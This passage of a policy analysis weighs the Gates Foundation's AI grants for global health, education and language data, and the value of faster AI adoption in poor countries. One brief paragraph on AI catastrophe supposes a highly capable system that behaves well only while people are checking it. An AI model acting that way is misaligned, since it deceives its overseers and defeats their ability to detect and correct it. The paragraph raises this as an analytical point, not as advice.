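Some governments do take the lead. India's agriculture ministry sent out the monsoon forecasts, with a nonprofit's help. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the development news site Devex that her country is choosing a handful of uses of AI to deploy widely because so many pilots elsewhere had no lasting results. When a government is this committed, a grant may bring a national programme forward by a few years, but it is less likely to be the only reason the programme exists.

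Grants can also displace government spending, according to the Center for Global Development post, when they are earmarked for particular programmes and kept outside government budgets. The post proposes giving $2.5 billion a year directly to six to ten of the poorest governments that are committed to reform, and another $50 million to help up to 30 countries decide which health care to buy. A ministry with that help could judge for itself whether AI Consult was worth more than extra drugs.

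According to the post's estimate, the direct funding would cost about $200 per healthy year gained, which is more than bed nets cost. The post's author manages one of the organisations that would do the advisory work. Still, the proposal is a useful alternative for a funder who worries that an AI tool will disappear when the grant ends.

### Does AI money displace other aid?

Bill Gates and Suzman have described AI's role in the aid crisis rather differently. At Davos in January, Gates said that AI could help reverse the recent setbacks in global health, according to the news site iAfrica. Suzman told Bishop that AI cannot make up for the cuts. *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (Rinaldi, 2026) reports that Suzman also said AI should add to ordinary funding for health and education, not replace it.

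Cuts to international health funding are far larger than the AI grants. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that this funding fell by 12% in 2025 and a further 5% in 2026. Donors now give about 16% less than they did in 2024. Britain cut $891 million this year and the United States cut $668 million. The health part of the Gates Foundation's AI pledge is about $200 million a year, less than a quarter of the British cut.

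Poor countries have tried to fill the gap. Government health spending per person in low-income countries grew by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but total spending, including aid, still fell by 3% a year.

The foundation does not seem to have raised its budget to pay for AI. It first announced its plan to spend $9 billion in 2026 four years in advance, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and Pollard describes AI as one of several areas that benefit from this record budget. Without the AI pledge, the foundation would probably have spent most of the $1 billion on something else. If that would have been vaccines, the loss could be considerable by the foundation's own estimate of what vaccines achieve.

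But the budget was growing, so spending on AI could rise without cuts elsewhere. Think Global Health estimates that the foundation's total health contributions rose by $249 million in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the foundation also gave $540 million over ten years to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which collects health data. IHME produced the funding estimates above, so they are not fully independent of the foundation.

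These figures suggest that AI received some new money that might otherwise have gone to other programmes, but none of them identifies a programme that lost existing funding to AI. Patients are still worse off if the other programmes would have done more good with the new money, even without cuts to existing services.

### Foreign suppliers and patient data

Academics began criticising the foundation soon after its first small AI grants. In a *BMJ Global Health* editorial, *The Gates Foundation’s new AI initiative*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) accused the foundation of favouring "magic bullet" technology for problems with political and historical causes. They thought putting language models into fragile health systems risked doing far more harm than good.

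The Penda trial found no increase in deaths or hospital admissions, which is some evidence against that prediction. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and Penda is much better organised than the health systems that worried Shaffer and colleagues.

Other critics focus on who controls the technology. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, according to Under Development, and own all fifty top-ranked models. A clinic network can limit its dependence by using software that works with several models, as Penda does. Price increases are a fairly small risk for such a network. With 400,000 visits a year, Penda would pay about $16,000 annually for the model, and tripling the price would add $32,000. A country that built its medical records around a single supplier would be in a much weaker position.

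The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific tools that countries adapt to their own languages and needs. Such tools could reduce dependence on the largest companies but might miss problems that a stronger general model would catch.

In *Artificial intelligence for global health*, Pujari, Reis and colleagues (2023) described the fear that language models would give technology companies control over private patient data that the companies could sell or exploit. Most of the group worked at the World Health Organization. *Colonialism in the new digital health agenda* objects more broadly that companies and philanthropies from rich countries are turning shared health knowledge into private property.

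Consent forms may not solve this. A sick patient with no other clinic nearby cannot easily refuse, and may not understand what a company could later do with the notes. Developers often scraped people's words from the internet without giving them a chance to refuse. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, called this the "original sin" of many AI tools in an interview with Pollard. Her organisation lets communities share language data on terms they choose.

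Devex reported in 2023 that the Gates Foundation had responded to early concerns with privacy and security assessments and plans for an outside panel on ethics and equity. The foundation could also use its grants to demand better terms, such as limits on what a company may keep or a requirement to share language data publicly. Even if the company would have released the tool without a grant, it might not have offered those protections.

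### Who sets the priorities?

Bain and Njei (2025), in *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, treat health AI as part of a longer dispute about outsiders who set the agenda for African research and take most of the benefits. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* acknowledges the fall in errors at Penda but argues that such results distract from the question of whose medical knowledge counts. AI Consult's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, which partly answers this objection, but the underlying model comes from an American company.

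Suzman accepts much of the diagnosis. In the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), he writes that the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI are concentrated in a few wealthy countries. He promises to strengthen local skills and support governments as they set their own priorities. But a month earlier, the foundation had decided how to divide its $1 billion. Governments may have a real say over individual projects, but they would have more say if they could also move money from AI to medicines.

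Some critics think medicines and staff should come first. *Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health* notes that many deaths in poor countries come from diseases doctors already know how to prevent or treat. It blames weak political commitment, unfair funding and poor governance, and argues that earlier breakthroughs such as antibiotics also failed to help people equally where health systems were weak. Under Development reports that about 40% of breast cancer patients in South Africa survive for five years, compared with 90% in the United States, and doubts that earlier detection by AI would close much of the gap where drugs and radiotherapy are scarce.

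African health workers who use AI make a similar point without rejecting the tools. Vyonne Njeri, the Penda clinical officer who found the baby's heart defect, spoke at a Gates Foundation event in Dakar in October. She said that AI supports her work but must never replace clinical judgement, and that patients still need trained staff, clinics they can reach and people they trust, according to THISDAY's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026). Speakers at the foundation's own event are unlikely to criticise it harshly, but Njeri has more direct experience of the tool than most of the academics.

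The aid cuts make her conditions harder to meet. Rinaldi describes drones that carry blood to remote clinics in Rwanda within minutes, while some of the clinics they serve are at risk of closing. AI Consult would face the same problem, because it depends on health workers to write the notes it checks.

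## If transformative AI arrives soon, which of these grants keep their value?

Patients keep any health they gain before transformative AI arrives, but software built around one model may be outdated within a year or two. Language data, medical records, internet connections, skilled staff and capable regulators could become more useful as AI improves, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The preparatory work that Coefficient Giving wants to fund might be worth more than an AI tool if transformative AI comes early.

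### Health gains and outdated tools

If AI Consult runs at Penda's current size from the start of 2027 until a far stronger system replaces it at the end of 2030, it would check about 1.6 million visits. At the trial's best estimate, it would prevent about 8,000 treatment failures, and replacing the tool would not undo that benefit. But the trial could not rule out that the tool doesn't improve health, in which case there would be no health benefit to preserve.

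A better harvest also keeps its value, because it feeds a family whatever happens later. The value of learning is less secure. A pupil who gets better at maths keeps the knowledge, but part of its value is higher pay as an adult, which AI might reduce.

A fine-tuned model is much less durable, because developers have to repeat some of the fine-tuning (further training on examples of the intended task) when they move to a newer model. The Gates Foundation's *Fab AI Foundation* (2026) records a $4 million grant to fine-tune small open-source models for African classrooms and help local education technology firms grow. By contrast, J-PAL's call for proposals for the joint fund that evaluates health tools excludes model training and accepts only tools that are ready to use.

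Fab AI's grant could still hold its value fairly well. Small models can run on cheap devices, so they may suit schools that can't use the largest models. Fab AI could also use the example lessons and tests it collects to tune the next small model, much as Jacaranda Health found that adding a language cost far less once its staff had learned how. The more of the $4 million that goes into data, tests and local firms, the more of the grant's value will last when the model is replaced.

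Tools can also go out of date when models don't improve. *A roadmap for medical large language models* points out that clinical guidelines, safety information and clinics' routines all change, so a medical model still needs work after it enters use. If nobody pays for updates after a grant ends, health workers may get outdated advice from the tool.

Hanney suggests in *There is no randomising a technological revolution* that some governments might do better to wait a few years until small, capable models are available, and meanwhile sort out their country's data and energy supply. He isn't sure this is correct, but he notes that the lenders, AI companies and consultancies that advise governments have little reason to recommend waiting.

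### Language data and the five-year commitment

The language coalition that the Gates Foundation announced in September has a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI handles poorly to use it in their own language and voice. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Microsoft, the World Bank and several African and Indian research groups. They plan to build shared data under open licences, develop tests that track progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent.

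The goal is numerical but loosely defined. A person may be able to use a tool without getting good answers from it, and the signatories have not said how accurate a tool must be to count. The announcement gives no budget, and the signatories will work out over the coming year how to govern the coalition. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps. In their joint statement with the Gates Foundation, the signatories acknowledge that many people will need electricity, a connection and a cheap device before better language tools can help them.

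Some work on AI for African languages was already under way. The Gates Foundation granted $5 million for language models and tools to help one billion people who mainly speak African languages, or half a cent per person (*Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). It also gave $2.2 million to African Next Voices, which TRT Global's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* describes as the largest effort so far to create AI-ready data in multiple African languages.

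Stronger AI could make this data more valuable or less. The more useful models become, the more speakers of a neglected language would lose if the models didn't understand it. TRT Global reports that these speakers can also pay more to process the same amount of text, which good data might help developers fix. But future models may learn a language from far fewer examples, and nobody knows how much data a model in 2030 will need for a language with 200,000 speakers.

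Grants for tests may keep their value longer than grants for training data. A health ministry that has 1,000 medical questions in a local language, with answers checked by doctors, can use them to test every new model before letting clinics use it. The ministry would have to keep some of the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and replace the questions once every model got them right.

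Medical data has a different advantage, because a ten-year record of what happened to patients takes ten years to collect, however capable AI becomes. Coefficient Giving agrees with the Gates Foundation on this, listing data on under-represented populations among the investments that take a long time to prepare. But ordinary clinic notes mostly record what a health worker thought and did, and only a minority of patients answered Penda's follow-up calls in the 2025 study. Paying for better follow-up might therefore do more for future AI than paying for more notes.

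### Records, connections and staff

A clinic with digital records can switch to a better model quickly, while one that uses paper may spend years getting ready. Digital records also make it cheaper to test new treatments. One of Coefficient Giving's example grants would develop rules for sharing data, with consent and privacy protections, so that researchers could run trials faster.

A records system designed for typing would lose value if future AI could listen to consultations and read photographed charts. Records can also be used to harm people. Rethink Priorities warns that AI makes surveillance cheaper, so authoritarian governments could combine data they already hold to watch citizens more closely. A records system might be worth much more after an advance in AI, but whether patients benefit depends on who controls it.

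Internet access has uses well beyond any one AI tool, so it is a fairly safe investment. It may not be the best one for a charity, because equipment wears out and phone companies will connect many places anyway. Coefficient Giving suggests an organisation that would make mobile internet cheaper through competition policy and help for regulators. If that worked, it would help people whom a grant for clinic connections would miss.

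Rethink Priorities uses the term "absorptive capacity" for the skills, institutions and infrastructure that let a country put new technology to use. A little direct evidence suggests that staff skills remain useful when the model changes. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that teachers in Sierra Leone had five to six hours of training, and that lessons continued after Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro about six weeks into the trial. The researchers reported one result for the whole period, so it isn't clear whether the new model helped pupils more. The two models also worked in much the same way. A system that could teach a whole class by itself would require teachers to have different skills, or might reduce the number of teachers needed.

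In clinics, hands-on skills will probably keep their value best. A clinical officer who learns to check a baby's heart will still be useful when a better model suggests the check, unless machines can examine patients too. Knowing how to use a particular 2026 program will not be worth much.

### Approval rules and public trust

If AI produces many new treatments, countries will need people who can judge them. Training good regulators takes years, and a clinic tool does little to help with that. Rethink Priorities notes that poorer countries often lack the expertise to check AI companies' claims about their products, and that companies under scrutiny in rich countries may go where oversight is weaker.

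The wording of a rule may become as outdated as software. A country that required a full trial for every new version of a model could keep a better one out of its clinics for years. Experienced staff who can rewrite the rules are therefore likely to stay useful longer than the rules. AI applications can help regulators a little if they supply evidence. The joint evaluation fund intends its larger studies to inform regulators as well as health ministries.

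The evidence on public trust is the thinnest. Patients who have had good experiences with AI Consult might accept a stronger tool sooner, but no study has followed patients from one generation of AI to the next. Earlier acceptance would also help only if the stronger tool is reliable. A run of poor projects could reduce trust. By 2012, Uganda had so many scattered mobile health pilots that its government put a moratorium on them, according to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026).

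### Do the grants finish in time?

All the funding in the table should end before about 2032, the cut-off for early arrival, though in some cases only shortly before. The last column is based on the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system and on the assumption that the probability rises steadily between the published dates.

| Funding | Length | Ends around | Chance that general AI comes first |
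|---|---|---|---|
| Fab AI's classroom models, $4 million | 29 months | December 2028 | About a third |
| Masakhane's African language tools, $5 million | 40 months | January 2029 | About a third |
| Study of AI farm advice, $2.5 million | 48 months | July 2030 | Just under half |
| Five-year language commitment, no stated budget | 60 months | September 2031 | Just over half |

These figures are for a capability, and its effects on farms and schools would come later. The figures would be much lower using Toby Ord's estimate of about one in five over the next five years.

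The farm study has the most awkward timing. The Gates Foundation's *International Food Policy Research Institute* (2026) records the four-year grant, which began in July 2026 and covers Africa and Asia. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2031, governments would have about 18 months to act on the final results. But places with one growing season may have only four harvests during the study, and in a shorter one, researchers could mistake the effect of a lucky year for the effect of good advice. The researchers could help by publishing results each season.

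Health studies can be quicker. The joint evaluation fund gives studies 3–12 months for tools in early use and 12–24 months for tools that are ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's preparatory grants also last up to two years by default.

The Gates Foundation's partnership with Anthropic will last four years. Dastin reported for Reuters that Anthropic's half is staff support and credits for its Claude models, while the foundation provides grants, programme design and expertise. If the credits can buy access to whichever Claude model is current, they will hold their value better than a tool tied to a model from 2026.

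### What a trial of today's model can teach in 2030

According to the Center for Global Development, planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models. At that rate, the 48-month farm study would span about a dozen generations. Hanney suspects that many trials of AI tools will be irrelevant by the time they are published.

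More of these trials are coming. About one in five trials that economists have registered so far in 2026 involve AI, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to fund large trials, though some will not be about AI.

A good result from an old model is still somewhat informative. If a 2026 model helps farmers choose better seeds, a 2030 model used in the same way will probably help at least as much. A bad result is harder to interpret, because either the model or the way people used it could be the cause. Researchers can find out which by recording what the tool recommended, whether anyone followed the advice and what happened next. Penda found that officers left most red-alert advice at least partly unused, which will remain useful to know after GPT-4o is no longer in use.

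The comparison group changes too. A 2026 trial might compare farmers who have an AI adviser with farmers who have none. By 2030 the second group may have a general chatbot better than the 2026 adviser. The Center for Global Development warns that trials may end up comparing AI that researchers provide with AI that people adopted on their own. In that case a funder would learn whether the specialized tool is worth paying for, but not how much AI helps.

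Several methods could make testing faster. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* recommends that funders ask whether the model gives reliable answers before they require a study of its impact. This can save a year of fieldwork on a tool that would never have worked. *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* (Alicea and McCormick, 2026) similarly advises researchers to build evidence in stages and learn how a tool works before testing whether it is effective.

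IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* sets out a cycle for tools that have passed these early checks:

1. Run one full trial against a group without the tool.
2. When the tool changes, randomly give some users the old version and some the new one.
3. If the final outcome takes too long to measure, use an early sign that predicted it in the full trial.
4. Run another full trial once the tool, its users or their circumstances have changed a lot.

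Suppose an AI tutor raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations in the full trial, and pupils with a new version then score 0.05 higher than pupils with the old one. The new version's total effect is roughly 0.25, assuming the old version still adds 0.20. That assumption might be false if pupils without the tutor now have good chatbots at home. IDinsight acknowledges that such assumptions become weaker as the full trial gets older.

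Researchers can also reuse data from patients in an earlier trial. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, developed a method for testing software that flags high-risk patients for further tests or treatment. For example, a new model might flag 1,000 people, 466 of whom the old model would also have flagged. The old trial already shows how people like those 466 fare with and without the extra care, so the new trial only has to recruit people like the other 534.

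In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, the method reduced recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The saving depends on how often the two models agree. Across six pairs of models for breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the overlap among the riskiest 5% of patients ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%. The patients, outcomes and treatment also have to be similar in both trials, and clinicians have to follow the software's recommendations.

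This might work for software that reads tuberculosis X-rays, which also sorts people by whether they need a further test. It would not work for AI Consult, because two language models rarely give the same advice about a patient, and Penda's officers often ignored the advice.

Google and Fab AI took a simpler approach in Sierra Leone by letting pupils use whichever Gemini model was current. The result therefore applies to teaching with a tool that keeps improving, which is more useful to a school than an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 alone. Ghahramani announced that Google would publish a guide to running similar trials. The lessons took nine weeks, so the trial cannot show whether pupils remember the maths a year later.

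The Center for Global Development also suggests testing a cheaper version alongside the best one, for example a model that runs on most phones. A government could then see what to expect from a tool it can afford. But governments take part in a smaller share of AI trials (10.7%) than of all trials (14.1%) on the largest economics registry. How to design a trial whose results apply to later models is still an open question.

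### Preparing for transformative AI

In June 2026 Deena Mousa of Coefficient Giving announced its $10–30 million call for work on how health and development funders should prepare for a world that AI has transformed. The sum equals 1–3% of the Gates Foundation's AI pledge. The call excludes AI applications, but Coefficient Giving may hold a separate call for them later. Coefficient Giving therefore disagrees with the Gates Foundation more about which work is missing than about whether AI tools are worth funding.

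Coefficient Giving describes several possible futures, which could overlap. In one, AI achieves many decades of biological progress in a few years and finds treatments for a wide range of diseases. The main obstacles would then be getting the treatments approved and delivering them, especially to poor people.

AI could also speed up some stages of research much more than others. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and seven years to test and approve (the figures are invented). If AI cuts discovery to six months, the total falls by only about a third, from 11 years to 7.5. If a poor country then takes another three years to approve the drug, that delay makes up 29% of its patients' total wait, compared with 21% before. Better trial sites and regulators would be worth more than they are today, and they take years to build.

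The economic futures differ even more. AI might cause growth rapid enough to make ending poverty technically possible, but someone would still have to share the money. Hanney criticises *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, for predicting an end to poverty by 2029 in both its scenarios. He thinks technologists who make such predictions have a poor grasp of economics and the world outside Silicon Valley.

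AI might take away the jobs that help poor countries grow. Many countries became richer by making goods cheaply for export, and some now sell services such as call centres and software work. If AI does these services for less, foreign companies will stop buying them from poor countries. Those countries will then lose jobs and tax revenue, leaving less money for clinics and schools. Rethink Priorities worries that automation in rich countries could close off factory exports too, because low wages would no longer be much of an advantage.

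Hanney thinks service jobs in countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines are at more immediate risk than factory jobs, but calls this a best guess and wants economists to track it. If those jobs were lost, a clinic tool would not replace the income. It might also become harder to run, since the government would have less money to pay for it.

Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to know in advance which future is coming, so it plans to make different bets for different outcomes. It says it has no firm view of what the best proposals will look like. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but it means some grants will probably fund preparation for outcomes that never happen.

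### Two preparatory grants and two AI tools

Coefficient Giving's examples include a new policy organisation that would work on access to AI-discovered treatments, and research into how countries can raise taxes when wages shrink. The table compares these ideas with AI Consult and with Fab AI's classroom models.

| Use of money | Cost | Before transformative AI | If it arrives early | If it arrives late |
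|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy organisation for new treatments | Over $1 million | Little direct benefit | Could bring treatments to poor patients sooner | Some use, if it also speeds up ordinary drug approvals |
| Research on taxes | $100,000–$1 million | Might help governments collect more tax | Could protect health budgets | Findings may be out of date when governments need them |
| AI Consult | About $0.04 a visit, plus everything except the model | Better treatment plans, perhaps better health | Clinics keep their records and skills but replace the model | Decades of use, if someone pays |
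| Classroom models | $4 million | Perhaps higher test scores | Lessons and tests carry over, but the models do not | Pupils can use what they learn for a whole career |

The policy organisation has the largest possible payoff and the weakest evidence. Suppose it costs $2 million, and AI discovers treatments that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year in poor countries. Making them available one month sooner would prevent about 8,300 deaths. If each person saved gained 50 healthy years, the organisation would need only a 5% chance of causing that speed-up to meet Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year. If there were only a 20% chance that AI would discover such treatments soon, the organisation would need a 24% chance of speeding them up by a month once they appeared, and a trial can't measure either probability.

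The tax research can be worth funding with a smaller effect because it costs less. In a low-income country of 50 million people whose government spends the typical $17 per person on health, a 10% cut would remove $85 million a year. If $850,000 of research had a 1% chance of preventing that cut for one year, it would, on average, preserve as much health spending as it cost. But this depends on a government acting on the findings. Coefficient Giving says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, which seems wise because many policy reports go unread.

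The evidence for AI Consult is much better than the evidence for either preparatory grant, even though its trial could not show a health benefit. Researchers know what it costs to run and how officers respond to it, and they could measure its effect with a larger trial. Requiring this kind of evidence would rule out nearly all preparatory work, but a funder who doesn't require it needs some other protection against wishful thinking, such as small first grants and outside reviewers.

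The two approaches can also support each other. A programme could run AI Consult in public clinics, pay to follow up patients and train the regulator's staff on the results. The country would then have better data and a more experienced regulator if transformative AI came early, and patients might still benefit from the tool if it came late. Rethink Priorities recommends this kind of combination, though its advice doesn't focus on superintelligence.

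### Catastrophe from AI itself

AI applications do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI or someone uses it to kill on a large scale. Coefficient Giving's call also excludes these dangers, because another of its funds covers them.

Bill Gates is worried about how companies have built AI, and said at the Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers event in September that "we failed to build in the right human values", Pollard reports. Mark Suzman said the language work must continue "full speed ahead", even as some of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development of advanced models. Both positions can be right, since recording speech in Malawi does not require a more powerful model, but the language work does not make powerful models safer.

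A supporter of AI applications could argue that using them in clinics can show how people come to rely on AI, when they overlook its mistakes and how quickly anyone notices. With the first version of AI Consult, for instance, dozens of harmful recommendations ended up in patients' notes. A health ministry that learned to report such errors and withdraw a faulty tool might be better prepared for more serious failures.

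A likely objection is that clinical errors and AI catastrophes are different problems. A wrong prescription harms one patient at a time, and doctors can find it by reading the notes. A catastrophe might come from a system much more capable than any clinic uses, perhaps one that behaved well whenever people were checking it. Experience in clinics may improve the reporting of ordinary errors, but it would do little to help people detect such a system.

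Goodwill might also make governments more willing to join an international agreement on AI's risks, because those whose citizens had benefited from AI would have a stake in keeping it safe. But they might be less willing to restrict companies that run their clinics and schools. Rethink Priorities warns that foreign suppliers could use a country's dependence on them as leverage over its policies. There is little evidence either way, so a funder should not count goodwill as a safety benefit.

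Stronger health systems may offer some protection if someone uses AI to design a dangerous virus, because trained staff with digital records could notice an outbreak sooner. But a funder that mainly wants to stop such an outbreak would probably get more for its money from laboratories and disease monitoring than from a tool that checks routine clinical notes.

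## How much is it worth to bring AI to poor countries sooner?

If transformative AI makes rich economies grow extremely fast, putting it to use in poorer countries a year sooner could be worth $42.6 trillion. This estimate comes from Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up economic growth, in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). If he is right, the Gates Foundation's $1 billion would add as much income as it cost by bringing adoption forward by 12 minutes. But the estimate assumes that machines take over nearly all work, including physical work, and AI tools that assist clinics or advise farmers may do little to hasten that.

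### A model of catch-up growth

The estimate depends on the adoption lag, the number of years poorer economies take to put a technology to productive use after the richest have done so. Long lags have widened income gaps before. In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's. It is now about one twenty-fifth, because the benefits of the Industrial Revolution reached Mali so slowly.

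Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Total output is:

Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how productive each worker is, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. The economy needs every task, so the tasks that people still do limit what extra machines can add. If machines do 40% of tasks, doubling the stock of machines raises output by about 32%. If they do 80%, doubling the stock raises output by 74%. If they do everything, output doubles, and the economy can use the extra output to build more machines. Growth therefore speeds up as AI automates more tasks.

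In the model, the share of tasks that AI automates rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. Growth in the richest economies climbs from 2% a year to 18%. The 18% comes from a simulation by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which a fully automated economy ends up investing 56% of its output. Latham-Proença uses this figure as a benchmark, not a forecast. If AI automated only half of the tasks people do now, growth in his model would peak at 7.7%.

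Poorer economies follow the same curve some years later. How many years depends on how fast machines get cheaper and how much less attractive they are to employers in poorer countries:

Lag = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage compares the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in a poor country with the same ratio in a rich one. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but loses money if it replaces one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity make the disadvantage worse. Comparing wages alone exaggerates it, though, because workers in richer countries usually get more done in a day.

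Suppose the disadvantage is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years. Costs fall to a half after three years, a quarter after six, an eighth after nine and a tenth after about ten, when automating a task starts to pay in the poorer country. The rule gives the same answer, since log₂(10) is about 3.3 and 3 × 3.3 is about 10.

Nobody has measured the tenfold disadvantage. Latham-Proença chose a ten-year lag mainly from historical evidence, then worked out what disadvantage it would imply.

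### How long past technologies took to spread

That evidence comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. The adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, averaged 42 years. Rich countries also wait for new technologies, so Latham-Proença instead looks at the gap between fast adopters (10th percentile) and slow ones (90th).

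| Technology | Year of invention | Years to reach fast adopters | Years to reach slow adopters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 16 | 71 | 55 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 24 | 69 | 45 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

New technologies now arrive in poor countries much sooner than they used to, but people there use them less. Comin and Mestieri found that, on average, countries outside the West used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones after it arrived, and this difference has grown over time. They estimate that differences in how technologies spread explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

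Latham-Proença starts from the lag of six to eight years for digital technologies and adds a few years for lower use, to get about ten years. That could easily be too short, because the model covers robots, drones and self-driving trucks as well as software, and these may spread more like tractors than like the internet. He therefore also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

Poor countries' lower use of AI may also be permanent, in which case it can't be properly described as a delay of some number of years. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, pointed out that many countries have never fully adopted electricity or computers. Latham-Proença agreed that his assumption of eventual catch-up is probably too optimistic, and replied that a less optimistic one would strengthen his case. A less optimistic assumption does make the total loss larger. But if poor countries would only ever get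 part of the boost, receiving it a year sooner would be worth less, and increasing their eventual use of AI would be worth more.

### What a year is worth

The central case makes these assumptions:

- AI takes 15 years to automate the richest economies, and poorer ones follow ten years behind.
- Growth reaches 18% a year once machines do everything.
- The calculation covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose incomes now average $4,200. China counts as one of the leading economies.
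- A dollar of income counts for 4% less with each year that passes.

With a ten-year lag, poorer countries have by year 25 missed ten years of extra growth at 16 percentage points a year, so their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag (e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5). Cutting the lag from ten years to nine adds $42.6 trillion of income in present value, more than a third of annual world output.

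Coefficient Giving also expresses this as the equivalent of saving 115 million lives, a figure converted from income gains rather than a count of deaths that faster adoption would prevent. It counts a 1% rise in one person's income for a year as 500 units of good and a year of healthy life as 100,000, so raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year counts as much as one healthy year. It counts 33 healthy years as one life. A funder who gave income less weight would get a lower figure from the same growth.

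The $42.6 trillion is the value at the start of the takeoff, whenever that is. If the takeoff began in 2040, discounting at the same 4% would reduce the value in 2026 to about $25 trillion.

### Why 12 minutes is too low a bar

A $1 billion grant would add a dollar of income for each dollar spent if it sped up adoption by about 12 minutes ($1 billion divided by $42.6 trillion is 0.0000235 of a year). But Coefficient Giving's funding bar is higher, at about 1,000 units of good per dollar. In the model, a year's faster adoption is worth 381 trillion units, so the grant would have to speed up adoption by about 23 hours to meet the bar.

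In the model, bringing AI to poor countries twelve minutes sooner is worth about 2,700 lives. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $370,000 per life. At Coefficient Giving's bar, $1 billion should do as much good as saving about 300,000 lives.

The 23-hour figure assumes that the money brings adoption forward for all 5.4 billion people. If it helped only one country of 54 million, adoption there would have to come about three months sooner, and if it reached only 5.4 million people, more than two and a half years sooner.

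A threshold this low should also make funders suspicious. No trial could detect a change of 23 hours in a lag of ten years, so nobody could show whether a grant had achieved it. Supporters of a new road, a university course or a conference on AI policy could all claim to shorten the lag by that much. The model doesn't help a funder choose between them, because nobody has estimated how many hours each would save per dollar.

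The same arithmetic makes small mistakes look disastrous, so a funder has to count tiny chances of doing harm as well as good. If a badly chosen supplier tied a country's ministries to poor software and delayed adoption by a few months, the loss could cancel out the benefits of many good grants.

Latham-Proença calls the number "too fragile for a literal bet" and doesn't present it as a grant evaluation. He leaves the question of which policies would shorten the lag for a later post. His narrower claim is that fast growth turns even a modest delay into a large income gap, which follows mathematically if the fast growth happens.

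### What if growth is slower?

Most forecasters expect much less than 18%. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

Economists are more cautious still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 14% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for US growth was 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% without assuming any scenario. The median forecast among employees of AI companies was also 2.5%.

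Latham-Proença replies that people who expected powerful AI have had a better record over the past five years than the sceptics. That is fair for AI's capabilities, but the model depends on GDP, and Todd's comparison of past forecasts found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP by now. Latham-Proença also says that the lower forecasts allow for regulation and other obstacles, whereas the 18% figure is for an economy that has overcome them. This explains why the forecasts differ but doesn't show which is more likely.

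*Unlocking the Potential*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Martin Schindler, Andrew Tiffin and colleagues (2026), estimates how much AI could add to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect by the share of workers and firms using AI and the saving on each task, then adds up the results across sectors. About four-fifths of jobs in the region involve little that today's AI can do. The paper estimates that AI would add 0.4% to the region's GDP over ten years if conditions stay as they are, and about 4% if countries adopt AI quickly and it also improves farming.

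The table shows how these forecasts change the value of faster adoption. The second and third rows keep the model's other assumptions. The IMF rows apply the African estimates to all 5.4 billion people and assume that getting a 4% gain one year sooner is worth about 4% of a year's income.

| How much AI raises growth | Value of a year's faster adoption (trillions of units) | Speed-up needed for $1 billion to meet the bar |
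|---|---|---|
| Rich economies reach 18% a year | 381 | 23 hours |
| Rich economies reach 5% a year | About 80 | About 5 days |
| Rich economies reach 3.5% a year | About 40 | About 9 days |
| IMF estimate with high adoption | About 11 | About 5 weeks |
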